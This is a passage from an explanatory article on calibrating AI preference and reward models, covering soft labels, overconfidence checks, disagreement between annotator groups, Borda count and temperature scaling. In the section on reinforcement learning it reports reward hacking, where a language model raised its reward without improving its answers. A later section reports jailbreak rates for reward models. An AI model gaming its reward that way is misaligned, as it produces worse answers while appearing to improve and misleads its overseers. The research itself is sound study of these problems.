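| HelpSteer3 | 3B | 79.4% → 77.7% | 0.169 → 0.178 | 60.9% → 60.3% | 0.267 → 0.285 |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% → 68.6% | 0.239 → 0.270 | 57.5% → 58.5% | 0.262 → 0.310 |

Replacing soft labels with majority labels changed accuracy on PPE by at most 2.2 points but worsened the Brier score in six of the eight comparisons. In all six, the majority-label model's Brier score was above 0.250, which is worse than predicting 50% every time, even though the model's accuracy was 56% to 60%. For the 3-billion-parameter model trained on PersonalLLM, PPE accuracy was 59.2% with soft labels and 59.5% with majority labels, but log loss rose from 0.729 to 1.251. Predicting 50% every time gives a log loss of 0.693.

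Training on majority labels did not worsen results on PPE with HelpSteer2, and with the largest model it improved the Brier score. HelpSteer2's developers had discarded the pairs with the widest disagreement, so there was probably less disagreement for soft labels to preserve. HelpSteer3 went through similar filtering, and majority labels hurt results less there than with MultiPref or PersonalLLM.

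Majority labels also raised accuracy on RewardBench in three of eight comparisons, most clearly with the 3-billion-parameter MultiPref model, but accuracy fell in the other five. The paper's summary that majority labels bring "moderate accuracy gains" is therefore too generous. The tables have no error bars, so small differences mean little, and one of the gains was over a model that scored below chance. RewardBench pairs have definite answers, so high confidence is appropriate there whenever the model picks the right answer.

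Soft labels don't fully solve the problem either. Three of the eight soft-label models also did worse than a coin flip on PPE's Brier score. The researchers counted each tie as half a vote for each response and dropped pairs that came out exactly even. With MultiPref's four voters, the smallest remaining soft label is 0.625, so the models never trained on the most evenly divided pairs.

Soft labels also gave smaller margins than majority labels in the paper, as expected from the loss argument. Smaller margins on every pair could account for the better Brier scores, even if the models were no better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. PPE can't be used to check this because it has only one vote per pair. The results are therefore compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose models became less confident without getting better at finding divided pairs.

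Research on image labels gives clearer evidence that soft labels help where people disagree. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) trained small models on images of handwritten digits. Models trained on human soft labels came significantly closer to the human distribution than models trained on the original or synthetic labels when people had labelled an image differently. Soft labels mostly did about as well as majority labels on images that people agreed about. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that we should expect such gains from training on the right target. It is less certain that they carry over to preference pairs, because a model has to judge how people will react to two long texts instead of whether a digit is hard to read.

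### Reinforcement learning with saturated rewards

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also used its reward models, which had 3 billion parameters and were trained on MultiPref, to improve a small Llama model's answers. A larger public reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the resulting answers to 500 held-out prompts as a stand-in for true quality.

In best-of-N sampling, with N from 1 to 64, soft-label and majority-label models performed about equally well, which makes sense because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. In reinforcement learning, the size of a reward also matters, because the algorithm weighs it against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Larger margins make that penalty relatively weaker. When a language model was trained with the majority-label model, its answers quickly got worse by UltraRM's scores. The researchers attribute this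 to reward hacking, meaning that the language model learned to raise its reward without improving its answers.

This is limited evidence that saturation caused the decline. A Gaussian reward model, which predicts a mean and a variance for each response, also got worse quickly, even though it was trained on soft labels. UltraRM is itself a reward model, so its scores may not match what people would prefer.

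### Signs of saturation

An evaluator can start by plotting a histogram of the model's predicted probabilities on pairs with repeated votes. If most predictions are near 0 or 1 while many of the votes are split, the model is saturated. The evaluator has to compare the predictions with the votes because predictions near 0 or 1 are correct on pairs where nearly everyone agrees. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison easy by drawing separate histograms for agreed pairs, ties and divided pairs. If the histograms look alike, the model's confidence does not vary with disagreement.

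A histogram can miss a model whose confidence is moderate but always about the same. The evaluator should therefore also group pairs by the majority's vote share and calculate the average size of the margin in each group. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct margins are:

| Share preferring the more popular response | 55% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

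Margins should fall toward zero as the vote share approaches one half. If they stay about the same size, the model isn't distinguishing close pairs from one-sided ones. If they fall but are several times too large throughout, the model ranks pairs by closeness but overstates its confidence. Nemotron's average margin on MultiPref was 7.33 where annotators agreed on a winner and 3.48 where most called a tie. A Bradley-Terry margin of 3.48 implies a 97% probability that one response is preferred, so treating Nemotron's margins as Bradley-Terry margins gives absurd predictions on those ties.

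With small panels, even a perfect model's margins will look as if they fall too gently from the unanimous group to the evenly split group, because some panels will by chance agree on pairs that divide people closely, and others will split on pairs where most people agree. To allow for this, the evaluator can simulate panels of the same size from the model's probabilities and group the pairs by the simulated votes. If the margins fall much more steeply across the simulated groups than across the real ones, the model's probabilities don't match how people's votes split.

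If a test set has only one vote per pair, log loss is a simpler check for overconfidence. A log loss above 0.693 is worse than the model would get by predicting 50% for every pair, so its margins are too large, even if its accuracy is high.

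## Finding disagreement between groups

A preference model can be well calibrated for voters as a whole and badly wrong for every group. Suppose 60% of voters belong to group 1, which prefers response A to response B 90% of the time, and 40% belong to group 2, which prefers A 15% of the time. The overall vote share for A is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. A model that predicts 60% matches the pooled votes exactly, but it is 30 points too low for group 1 and 45 points too high for group 2.

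| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer A | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Model's prediction | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy on individual votes | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Model's expected Brier score | 0.180 | 0.330 | 0.240 |
| Best possible score for a model that knows the group | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.105 |

If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the variance of one vote is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Part of it comes from differences between the groups and the rest from differences within them:

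between groups: 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0.15 − 0.60)² = 0.135

within groups: 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.105

More than half of the disagreement on this pair therefore depends on which group the voter belongs to. In a uniform population, where every person has a 60% chance of choosing A, the between-group part is zero and the within-group part is the full 0.24. The pooled votes look the same in both populations, but in the uniform one no information about the voter could improve on a prediction of 60%.

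If only 30% of a product's users belong to group 1, the share for A falls to 37.5% in the divided population but stays at 60% in the uniform one. The model then picks the wrong favourite for the divided population.

The same is true of a head-to-head win rate. Suppose people prefer chatbot X's answer to chatbot Y's in 60% of comparisons. If everyone prefers X 60% of the time, a company loses nothing by offering X to all its users. But if the users are divided as in the example, giving X to group 1 and Y to group 2 would give people their preferred answer 88% of the time.

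### Why vote shares can't reveal the groups

More anonymous votes on the same pair only make the estimate of 60% more precise, and votes on other pairs may not help either. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50/50, as it would if the two halves ranked them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y instead. But Y is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the population in the second.

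Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. They therefore look for any set of reward models that reproduces the shares, without trying to recover the real groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no estimator that minimises an average loss over the data, as reward-model training does, can reliably recover how much the reward difference between two responses varies across people.

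Forced choices can also hide that many annotators have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly which populations are compatible with a given vote share when annotators are anonymous and must choose. If A gets 60% of the votes, as many as 80% of annotators might be indifferent, because they could split evenly while the remaining 20% all prefer A. When two populations have the same vote shares, any test for telling them apart using only these votes must be wrong at least half the time about one of them.

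Ignoring the groups can give a result that suits nobody. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators who compare coffees at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. A model trained as if all the choices came from one person learned to serve lukewarm coffee. In a second simulation, one annotator liked short sentences and the other liked long ones, and the resulting language model often wrote medium-length sentences.

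A model with stronger assumptions can sometimes recover the groups. In the coffee example, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two tastes without annotator identities, with a model built for more than one annotator. The same approach failed on the sentences.

### Data that separate the two populations

The most direct method is to record each voter's group. In the divided population, 50 votes from each group would easily show the 75-point gap. A 10-point gap is harder to find. Near an even split, it takes about 200 votes from each group for the gap to reach twice its standard error. This method can only detect disagreement between groups that someone thought to record.

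If the dataset has annotator codes, an evaluator can look for consistent differences between annotators without specifying any groups. Suppose A is always the longer response in a set of pairs like the example. For each annotator, the evaluator subtracts the model's prediction from each vote and averages the differences separately over each half of the annotator's pairs. If the same people favour long answers more than the model predicts in both halves, the two averages will be correlated across annotators. If each half has 20 votes and all members choose at their group's rate, the correlation would be about 0.96 in the divided population and zero in the uniform one.

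Asking the same person about the same pair twice also works. Saravanan and colleagues prove a simple relation, which can be written in terms of each person's chance of choosing A:

(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person's two answers differ) = 2 × variance of that chance across people

In both populations, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time. In the uniform population, one person's two answers also differ 48% of the time, so the gap between the two rates is zero. In the divided population, one person's two answers differ 21% of the time if each member chooses at their group's rate. The gap is then 27 points (0.27), twice the between-group variance of 0.135.

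Repeat judgments measure lasting differences between people, whether or not they form recognisable groups. If 90% of group 1 always chose A and the other 10% always chose B, and the members of group 2 were just as consistent, nobody's answer would change and the gap would be the full 48 points. The relation also assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will make the disagreement look more lasting than it is, so it is best to leave some time between the two questions.

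Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a small subset of the data and letting some annotators decline to choose. In their simulations, repeats identified pairs that persistently divided people, while the option to decline identified pairs on which many people had no preference. Evaluators needed both methods to distinguish these two kinds of pairs from pairs with mostly random answers. They did not test the methods with human annotators.

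### Separating inconsistency from lasting disagreement

An earlier method came from research on toxic comments, where classifiers often scored well on technical measures but people thought poorly of them in use. In 2021, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues introduced the disagreement deconvolution. It estimates how consistently each annotator answers to separate their stable opinion from noise, which Stanford HAI describes as ambivalence, inconsistency and misunderstanding. It then compares the classifier's prediction with each annotator's stable opinion instead of with one majority label. According to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), the method can adjust any standard measure of classification.

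On one toxicity task, the adjustment lowered a classifier's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.73. The classifier predicted an aggregated label well but was much worse at predicting what individual people thought.

The two-group example shows what such a correction can do to vote shares. Suppose everyone has a fixed preference but accidentally picks the other response 10% of the time. The stable share is then

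(observed share − 0.1) / 0.8

This correction changes the overall share only from 60% to 62.5%, but group 1's share rises from 90% to 100% and group 2's falls from 15% to about 6%. Group 1 is therefore unanimous, and all of its apparent disagreement is accidental. A model of people's next votes should still predict 90% for group 1, because people will keep making accidental choices. The corrected share is a better target for a developer who wants to know people's lasting preferences.

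*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to avoid mistaking unusual taste for noise. Its statistical model is designed to remove unreliable labels while preserving systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional methods of combining annotations.

### Checking each group

To check a preference model by group, an evaluator needs individual votes with each voter's group recorded. It is best to choose the groups before looking at the results, and to report the number of people and votes in each. With 50 independent votes, the standard error of a vote share near one half is about 0.07, so an observed share of 60% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 625 votes. If the 50 votes come from only five people, the standard error is larger than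 0.07.

The easiest measure to start with is each group's accuracy against individual votes. In the example it is 90% for group 1 and 15% for group 2, so the response the model scores higher is the wrong one for most of group 2. The evaluator should compare each group's accuracy with that group's ceiling, which is 90% for group 1 and 85% for group 2.

The next step is to calculate a calibration slope for each group. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) does this by fitting a straight line through the points of each group's ten-bin reliability diagram. The ideal slope is 1. A lower slope means the model is overconfident, and a higher slope means it is underconfident.

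Counting the example pair in both orders gives predictions of 60% and 40%. In group 1, the observed frequencies are 90% and 10%, so the slope is 4. In group 2, they are 15% and 85%, so the slope is −3.5. A negative slope means the group tends to prefer the response the model ranks lower. For everyone together, the slope is exactly 1.

Parappan and Henao also report a bias, which is the height of the fitted line where the prediction is zero. When each preference pair is counted in both orders, the bias adds no information beyond the slope. The line always passes through the point where the prediction and the vote are both 50%, so the bias equals 0.5 × (1 − slope). A more useful check puts the responses in a meaningful order, such as longer first, and subtracts the average prediction from the average vote. If A is the longer response, the result is +0.30 for group 1 and −0.45 for group 2, so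 the model underestimates group 1's preference for long answers and overestimates group 2's.

Errors can still cancel within a group, for example if group 1 favours long answers about science and short answers about cooking. Comparing each group's Brier score with the best possible score for that group captures these errors. Estimating the best possible score requires at least two votes from the same group on some pairs.

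### Many overlapping groups

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a problem that affects combinations. Suppose a model predicts 60% for everyone, and four equally large groups have these true shares:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Older | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for women, men, younger people and older people, but its predictions are off by 20 points for every person in the table. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap.

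Checking each group separately takes a lot of data. With 14 groups and ten bins per group, an evaluator has 140 frequencies to check. At 50 votes per bin, that requires 7,000 entries, although one vote can count toward several groups. Even a perfect model would miss by more than two standard errors in about seven of the 140 bins, so one bad bin isn't evidence of a problem. The evaluator should confirm any surprising result on new votes.

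Tax, Haimovich and colleagues argue in *MCGrad* (2025) that companies have rarely used multicalibration because existing methods need someone to list the groups, don't scale well, or worsen other measures such as log loss. Their algorithm, developed mainly at Meta, doesn't require a list of groups. But an algorithm can only find groups that are reflected in the data, so it would still miss the divided population in a preference dataset without information about annotators.

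When two groups have different vote shares on the same pair, a model that gives everyone the same prediction can't be right for both, however much it is trained. To be calibrated for both groups in the example, the model needs some information about the voter as an input. If that information isn't available, the per-group results still show which groups the single prediction fits badly.

### Calibration across value groups

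Parappan and Henao's method gives the model this extra input. It groups annotations by the reasons annotators gave, by an expert-written list of values, or by annotators' demographic traits. The model learns a separate adjustment for each group. On rating tasks, training also penalises a gap between a group's predicted and observed labels. On preference pairs, the model instead learns a temperature for each group and divides the margin by it, so the same margin can mean more confidence for one group than for another.

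They compared the method with several others, including a model trained on majority labels. The slopes and biases below are averages across groups, and the ± values are standard deviations between groups.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy or AUROC | Slope | Bias | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, preferences | Majority labels | 0.61 | 1.13 ± 0.15 | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.59 |
| | New method | 0.64 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.03 | 0.62 |
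| DICES, chatbot safety | Majority labels | 0.66 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.58 |
| | New method | 0.76 | 1.02 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.68 |
| DIVE, image safety | Majority labels | 0.57 | 0.44 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.51 |
| | New method | 0.68 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 0.61 |

The first score is pairwise accuracy for HH-RLHF and AUROC for the two safety datasets. The minority score measures how close predictions come to the labels of annotators who disagreed with the majority. With two options, it is the average probability that the model gives to the minority's choice. A higher score isn't always better, because on a 60/40 pair, a model that predicts the shares correctly without knowing the voter's group scores 0.40, while a coin flip scores 0.50. The minority score is informative only alongside the calibration results.

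DICES and DIVE provide the best evidence about groups of people, because their groups are demographic. On both, the model trained on majority labels was overconfident on average across groups, and the new method brought the slopes close to 1. But both tasks are safety ratings, so the results may not carry over to preferences.

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 preference pairs, is closer to the subject but harder to interpret. Its seven groups are values associated with each pair, such as information seeking or civility, so the result shows calibration across kinds of content rather than kinds of people. Each pair also has only one vote, so majority labelling had no minority votes to discard, and it is unclear what the minority score measures. Parappan and Henao attribute the majority-label model's uneven slopes to suppressed disagreement, but a model that did use the value groups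 had slightly more uneven slopes, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

Some of the method's best results come from a dataset of moral judgments, and these results need even more caution. A language model sorted each judgment into a value group after reading both the judgment and the annotator's explanation, so the group could reveal the judgment being predicted. In real use, a system has to know a person's group before that person votes.

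### Hidden context and Borda count

A voter's group is an example of hidden context, information that affects people's preferences but isn't given to the model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, also use the term for things like moods, random slips and different instructions to different annotators. They proved that an ordinary reward model trained on votes from different contexts ranks responses by Borda count, if it has unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs and is flexible enough to give any response any reward.

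The Borda count of a response is its average vote share against all the alternatives. Ranking by Borda count can put a different response on top than majority voting would. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins the majority vote against both B and C, but B has the higher Borda count because its average vote share is 70%, compared with 60% for A.

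| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to both alternatives, but B has the highest Borda count because nobody ranks it last. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these shares gives the following predictions:

| Comparison | True share | Fitted prediction |
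|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The majority preferences in this example contain no cycle, so some set of rewards would pick the majority's choice on every pair. Training with log loss doesn't find such rewards, even with unlimited data. The reward model gets the pair A and B wrong and scores only 67% against majority labels. Some of a reward model's errors in accuracy and calibration can therefore come from combining people with different tastes rather than from a lack of training.

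The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If annotators compared only A and B, the model would correctly rank A higher. Annotators can also change the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, the Borda count of B would drop to 40% and A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a model have a reason to do this.

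Borda count also ignores how much people care. In an example from the paper, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information slightly annoys 80% of users, who each lose 1 point, and helps the other 20%, who each gain 20 points. The average benefit is 3.2 points, but 80% of votes go against including the information. The votes would be the same if the low-income students gained only 1 point each. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

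### Reward models that predict a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. One version predicts a mean and a variance. If μ is the mean and σ² the variance, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger variance moves the prediction toward 50%. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed reward levels.

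To estimate how much hidden context affects a dataset, they compute

r² = variance of the mean rewards / (variance of the mean rewards + average predicted variance)

A low r² means much of the variation in reward comes from factors missing from the model's input. This was tested on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged helpfulness in one half of the data and harmlessness in the other. The input didn't indicate which standard applied to each pair, so combining the halves created hidden context.

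| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², fixed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but their r² values differ a lot, so an r² of 0.53 doesn't mean that 47% of the disagreement is due to hidden context. The fixed-levels model gave the same 0.53 on harmlessness data alone. Comparing r² makes sense only between datasets scored with the same version.

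The experiment also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate below is how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is pairwise accuracy on ordinary helpfulness data.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
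| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious models score each response by the 1st percentile of the rewards predicted for it, which penalises responses whose reward is uncertain. In the model with fixed reward levels, this cut the jailbreak rate by more than half without changing helpfulness accuracy. Both distributional models, which predict a range of rewards, did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model until they used this score.

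A response may get a wide range of rewards because two groups disagree about it or because everyone is unsure, so a wide range doesn't prove that there are groups. These models learn from anonymous votes, so the limits on what such votes can reveal still apply. The estimated variance also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and on treating the rewards of the two responses as independent. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses with the widest ranges, which is a sensible way to decide where to collect annotator information or repeat judgments.

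### How much demographic groups explain

Critics of demographic grouping argue that people of the same age, gender and background still disagree. Halpern and colleagues give this as one reason to avoid predefined groups, and add that a person's preferences change with context. Very narrow groups also contain too few votes to be useful.

Parappan and Henao measured how much disagreement disappears when raters are compared only with people who share their traits. On DICES, where 60 people rated each of 990 conversations, matching raters by gender alone removed 2% of the disagreement. Adding ethnicity raised this to 21%, age to 38%, location to 46% and education to 51%.

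Much of that rise could come from the groups getting smaller. The five traits allow 120 combinations, twice the number of raters per conversation, so many combinations must contain only one or two people. A lone rater can't disagree with anyone. Two raters who flipped coins would agree half the time, so groups of two would appear to remove about 50% of the disagreement even if the traits explained nothing. The figure for gender, which is close to zero, is more trustworthy because its groups are large. The paper's 92% figure for DIVE, with three traits and 30 combinations, may be inflated in the same way as the five-trait figure.

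Predictions on new conversations are a better test, because using small groups doesn't automatically improve them. When Parappan and Henao trained on DICES without the penalty for group mismatch, real demographic groups gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for random groups. Demographic traits therefore contain some information about how people rate safety.

Demographic traits may be weak predictors of how people use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters, Raj fitted a line that converts a reward model's output into that person's scores. Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted the differences between these lines. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining effect was that gender explained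 1.8% of the variation in how high or low people's scores were overall.

Individual raters still differed enough that adjusting the predictions for each one reduced the typical error on new scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, while pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3%. But a person who gives everything high scores may prefer the same responses as everyone else, so the result doesn't show that demographics are equally uninformative about preferences.

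Demographic checks still help a developer find out whether a product works for a particular group, such as older users. But a model that is calibrated for every demographic group may still be wrong about people whose tastes cut across those groups. If the dataset has annotator IDs, the evaluator can subtract each group's average error from its members' errors and repeat the comparison between two halves of each annotator's votes. If the errors in the two halves still correlate, annotators differ in consistent ways that the demographic groups don't capture.

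## Correcting an overconfident preference model

The simplest way to correct an overconfident preference model is to shrink all its margins by the same factor, which requires no retraining. If the margins don't distinguish close pairs from one-sided ones, the developer has to retrain the model on people's votes. More elaborate models predict a range of rewards for each response or combine the votes of several reward models.

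### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every margin by the same positive number, the temperature T:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin / T))

A temperature above 1 moves every prediction toward 50%. The developer tries different values on pairs kept out of training and chooses the value with the lowest log loss.

How much this correction helps depends on the model. In the four-pair example, Model A gives the popular response a 99% probability on every pair. Suppose a new Model D has margins exactly three times too large.

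| Pair | True share | Model A | Model A, T = 4.7 | Model D | Model D, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 72.5% | 99.99% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% | 72.5% | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 99% | 72.5% | 77% | 60% |
| 4 | 55% | 99% | 72.5% | 65% | 55% |

Temperature scaling makes Model D's predictions exactly right on every pair. It lowers Model A's expected Brier score from 0.270 to 0.199, but Model A still gives the same prediction for a nearly unanimous pair as for an almost evenly divided one, because no temperature can produce different predictions for pairs with the same margin. Dividing the margins by a temperature also never changes which response has the higher reward, so it can't correct any wrong picks.

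The developer should fit T to individual votes. On these four pairs, the popular response always wins under majority labels, so fitting to them would push T toward zero and make both models even more confident. One vote per pair is enough, since T is the only number to estimate. With 1,000 votes, Model A's corrected prediction of 72.5% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Li and colleagues tested temperature scaling on Gemma-2-9B as a judge. As described earlier, it brought the judge's probabilities closer to the simulated vote shares without changing its agreement with the majority. ECE also fell, from 0.1285 to 0.0827, but they computed it against majority labels, so the distance from the vote shares is better evidence that the probabilities improved. Scaling did not reduce the judge's sensitivity to response order; the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 79.6% of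 pairs before and after scaling.

Other simple corrections worked less well on Gemma. One method shows the judge an empty question, measures which answer it leans toward, and subtracts that bias. This increased the mean squared distance between the judge's probabilities and the vote shares from 0.116 to 0.138. Another method asks the judge the same question 30 times and uses the fraction of verdicts for each response as its probability, which gave a distance of 0.122. Repeated answers from one judge measure that judge's consistency, which needn't match how much people disagree.

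### A correction with more parameters

A larger correction can do almost as well as retraining, at least on one task. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had graded as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. The annotators graded each comment by itself rather than in preference pairs, and all five gave the same grade on only 4.1% of the comments.

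The researchers started with a model trained on majority labels and applied a series of corrections to it. Their Brier score measures the squared distance between the predicted split and the annotators' actual split. They estimated by simulation that even a perfect model would score 0.069, because five annotators are a small sample.

| Step | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
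| Training on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Larger correction, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-parameter correction, fitted to annotators' splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on annotators' splits, plus the same correction | 0.137 | 70% |

The 12-parameter correction computes a new score for each of the three grades from the logarithms of all three original probabilities, using three weights and a constant per score. Fitting the parameters with one label per comment worked almost as well as using all five.

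Temperature scaling helped here even with majority labels because the original model picked the wrong grade often enough for those labels to reveal its overconfidence. With majority labels, a model that identified the majority more reliably would get too little correction.

The larger correction is less useful for a preference model. With only two options, it has three parameters that matter. If swapping the two responses must also swap their probabilities, only the temperature remains. The larger correction also added nothing to temperature scaling on the study's two other datasets, which covered irony and abusive language. Temperature scaling alone achieved 63% of the possible improvement on irony and 27% on abuse.

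Correcting the model's probabilities did little to help it identify comments that people disagree about. Its uncertainty detected these comments with an AUROC of only 0.54, and it stayed near chance after calibration. On the irony data, calibration improved the fit to both men's and women's labels, but the Brier score for women's labels was still about 0.04 worse. Training on the split in annotators' labels didn't close this gap either.

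### Training on people's votes

If a model's margins are about the same on close and one-sided pairs, it has to learn what divides people. A developer can retrain an ordinary reward model using vote shares instead of majority labels in the log loss. Li and colleagues tested two ways to train a language-model judge that writes its probability as text.

The first is supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, in which the judge learns to write the observed vote share. The second is reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The judge writes a probability q that response B is better and receives

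reward = 1 − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 if the voter chose A. An answer without a readable probability earns zero. If 60% of people prefer B, a judge that writes 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while one that writes 0.99 earns only 0.61. The researchers also tried a reward based on log loss. In both methods, they added a copy of each pair with the responses swapped and the label reversed.

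The simulated votes came from seven personas, such as a technical specialist or someone who likes short answers. The "everyday user" persona appeared four times as often as any other persona. The table compares the results with those of the untrained judges, using the probabilities they assigned to the letters "A" and "B".

| Judge | Method | Squared distance from vote shares | Agreement with majority | ECE against majority labels |
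|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Untrained | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 |
| | Vote shares | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 |
| | Single votes, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 |
| | Single votes, log reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Untrained | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| | Vote shares | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
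| | Single votes, Brier reward | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |
| | Single votes, log reward | 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.147 |

Single votes with the Brier reward gave the smallest distance from the vote shares and the highest agreement for both judges. The log reward did worse, possibly because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable. The paper's claim that its trained judges beat the alternatives "across all metrics" is too strong, since temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on Gemma.

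Measured by distance from the vote shares, temperature scaling also did better than supervised training on those shares with Gemma, and almost as well with Qwen. A developer should therefore try it before retraining, and again afterward. In the cyberbullying study, calibration still improved the Brier score of the model trained on annotators' splits, from 0.155 to 0.137.

Another experiment with Qwen helps separate the effect of the data from that of the training algorithm. Li and colleagues trained a judge with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and it did worse than the one trained on 50,000 single votes. This supports their view that more varied prompts help. The experiment measured agreement and ECE against majority labels, so it doesn't show how much the variety improves predictions of the vote share.

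Even the best judge was far from the simulated shares, with a squared distance of 0.076. Sampling noise from the ten independent votes per pair can account for at most 0.025 of that. The remaining 0.051 corresponds to a typical error of about 23 percentage points.

Training fixed some mistakes that temperature scaling can't. The best Gemma judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 89% of pairs, up from 80%, and Qwen improved from 65% to 90%. Some of the progress on vote shares must also come from picking the right favourite more often. The results don't show whether the judges became less confident specifically on divided pairs. Overconfidence on those pairs remained when Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's vote.

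The test on PandaLM's human votes measures only agreement with the majority. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward scored 73.2%, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. On JudgeBench, where every pair has a correct answer, the same Gemma judge scored 46.6%. The researchers conclude that training on preferences didn't harm performance on factual tasks, but they give no JudgeBench score for the untrained Gemma, so we can't tell whether it did.

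### Rewards with a mean and a variance

An ordinary reward model can't distinguish a pair that everyone calls a tie from one that splits people evenly, since both get a margin near zero. A Gaussian reward model can represent the first pair with small variances and the second with large ones.

Preference pairs alone don't determine the size of those variances. Suppose two responses have mean rewards of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts that 76% of people prefer the first. If the means are 10 and 0 and the standard deviations are 10, the prediction is still 76%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that the predicted probabilities stay the same if you multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number or add a constant to all the means.

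The multiplier can differ between prompts because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. A Gaussian model might therefore predict a much larger variance for one prompt than for another, even if people disagree equally about the responses to both.

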